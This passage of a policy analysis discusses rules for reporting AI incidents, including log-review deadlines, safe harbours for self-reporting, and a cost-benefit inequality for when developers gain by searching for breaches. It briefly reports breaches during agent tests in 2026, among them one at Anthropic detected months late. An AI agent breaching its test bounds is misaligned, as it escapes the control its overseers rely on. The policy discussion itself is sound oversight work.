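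A deadline also can't shorten the time before a company notices an incident, which was about two months for the false tip in Philadelphia.

Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, an idea with some support in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to require incident reports and pre-release tests for dangerous hacking abilities.

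Most of the 2026 breaches happened during tests, so requiring developers to test before release would not have uncovered them, and requiring them to read the test records afterwards would have done more. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that organisations set targets for how quickly they detect incidents and face consequences, such as an outside audit, when they miss them. A law could go further and require developers to check the logs of every agent test within two weeks. The reporting deadline would start at the end of those two weeks, whether or not the developer had checked. Under this rule, Anthropic, which found its April breach on 24 July, would have had to find it by mid-May.

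Any fixed minimum will become outdated, and some companies will do no more than it requires. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the reporting rules as it learns, including by no longer requiring reports of events that are now well understood. This would help more with outdated rules than with companies that do only the minimum.

Protection for candid reports and a channel for outsiders can help with those companies, because they change what a company gains by looking. It is better off finding a breach itself if

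*cost of finding and reporting it < chance that somebody else exposes it × cost if they do*

Suppose a developer would pay $1 million in total to search its logs, report a breach and settle a reduced fine, but would lose $20 million if someone else exposed the breach. Searching is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure is above 5%. Without the reduced fine, the total might be $5 million, and the chance would have to be above 25%. A safe harbour lowers the cost of self-reporting, while protections for victims, employees and evaluators who report breaches make exposure more likely. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to either policy.
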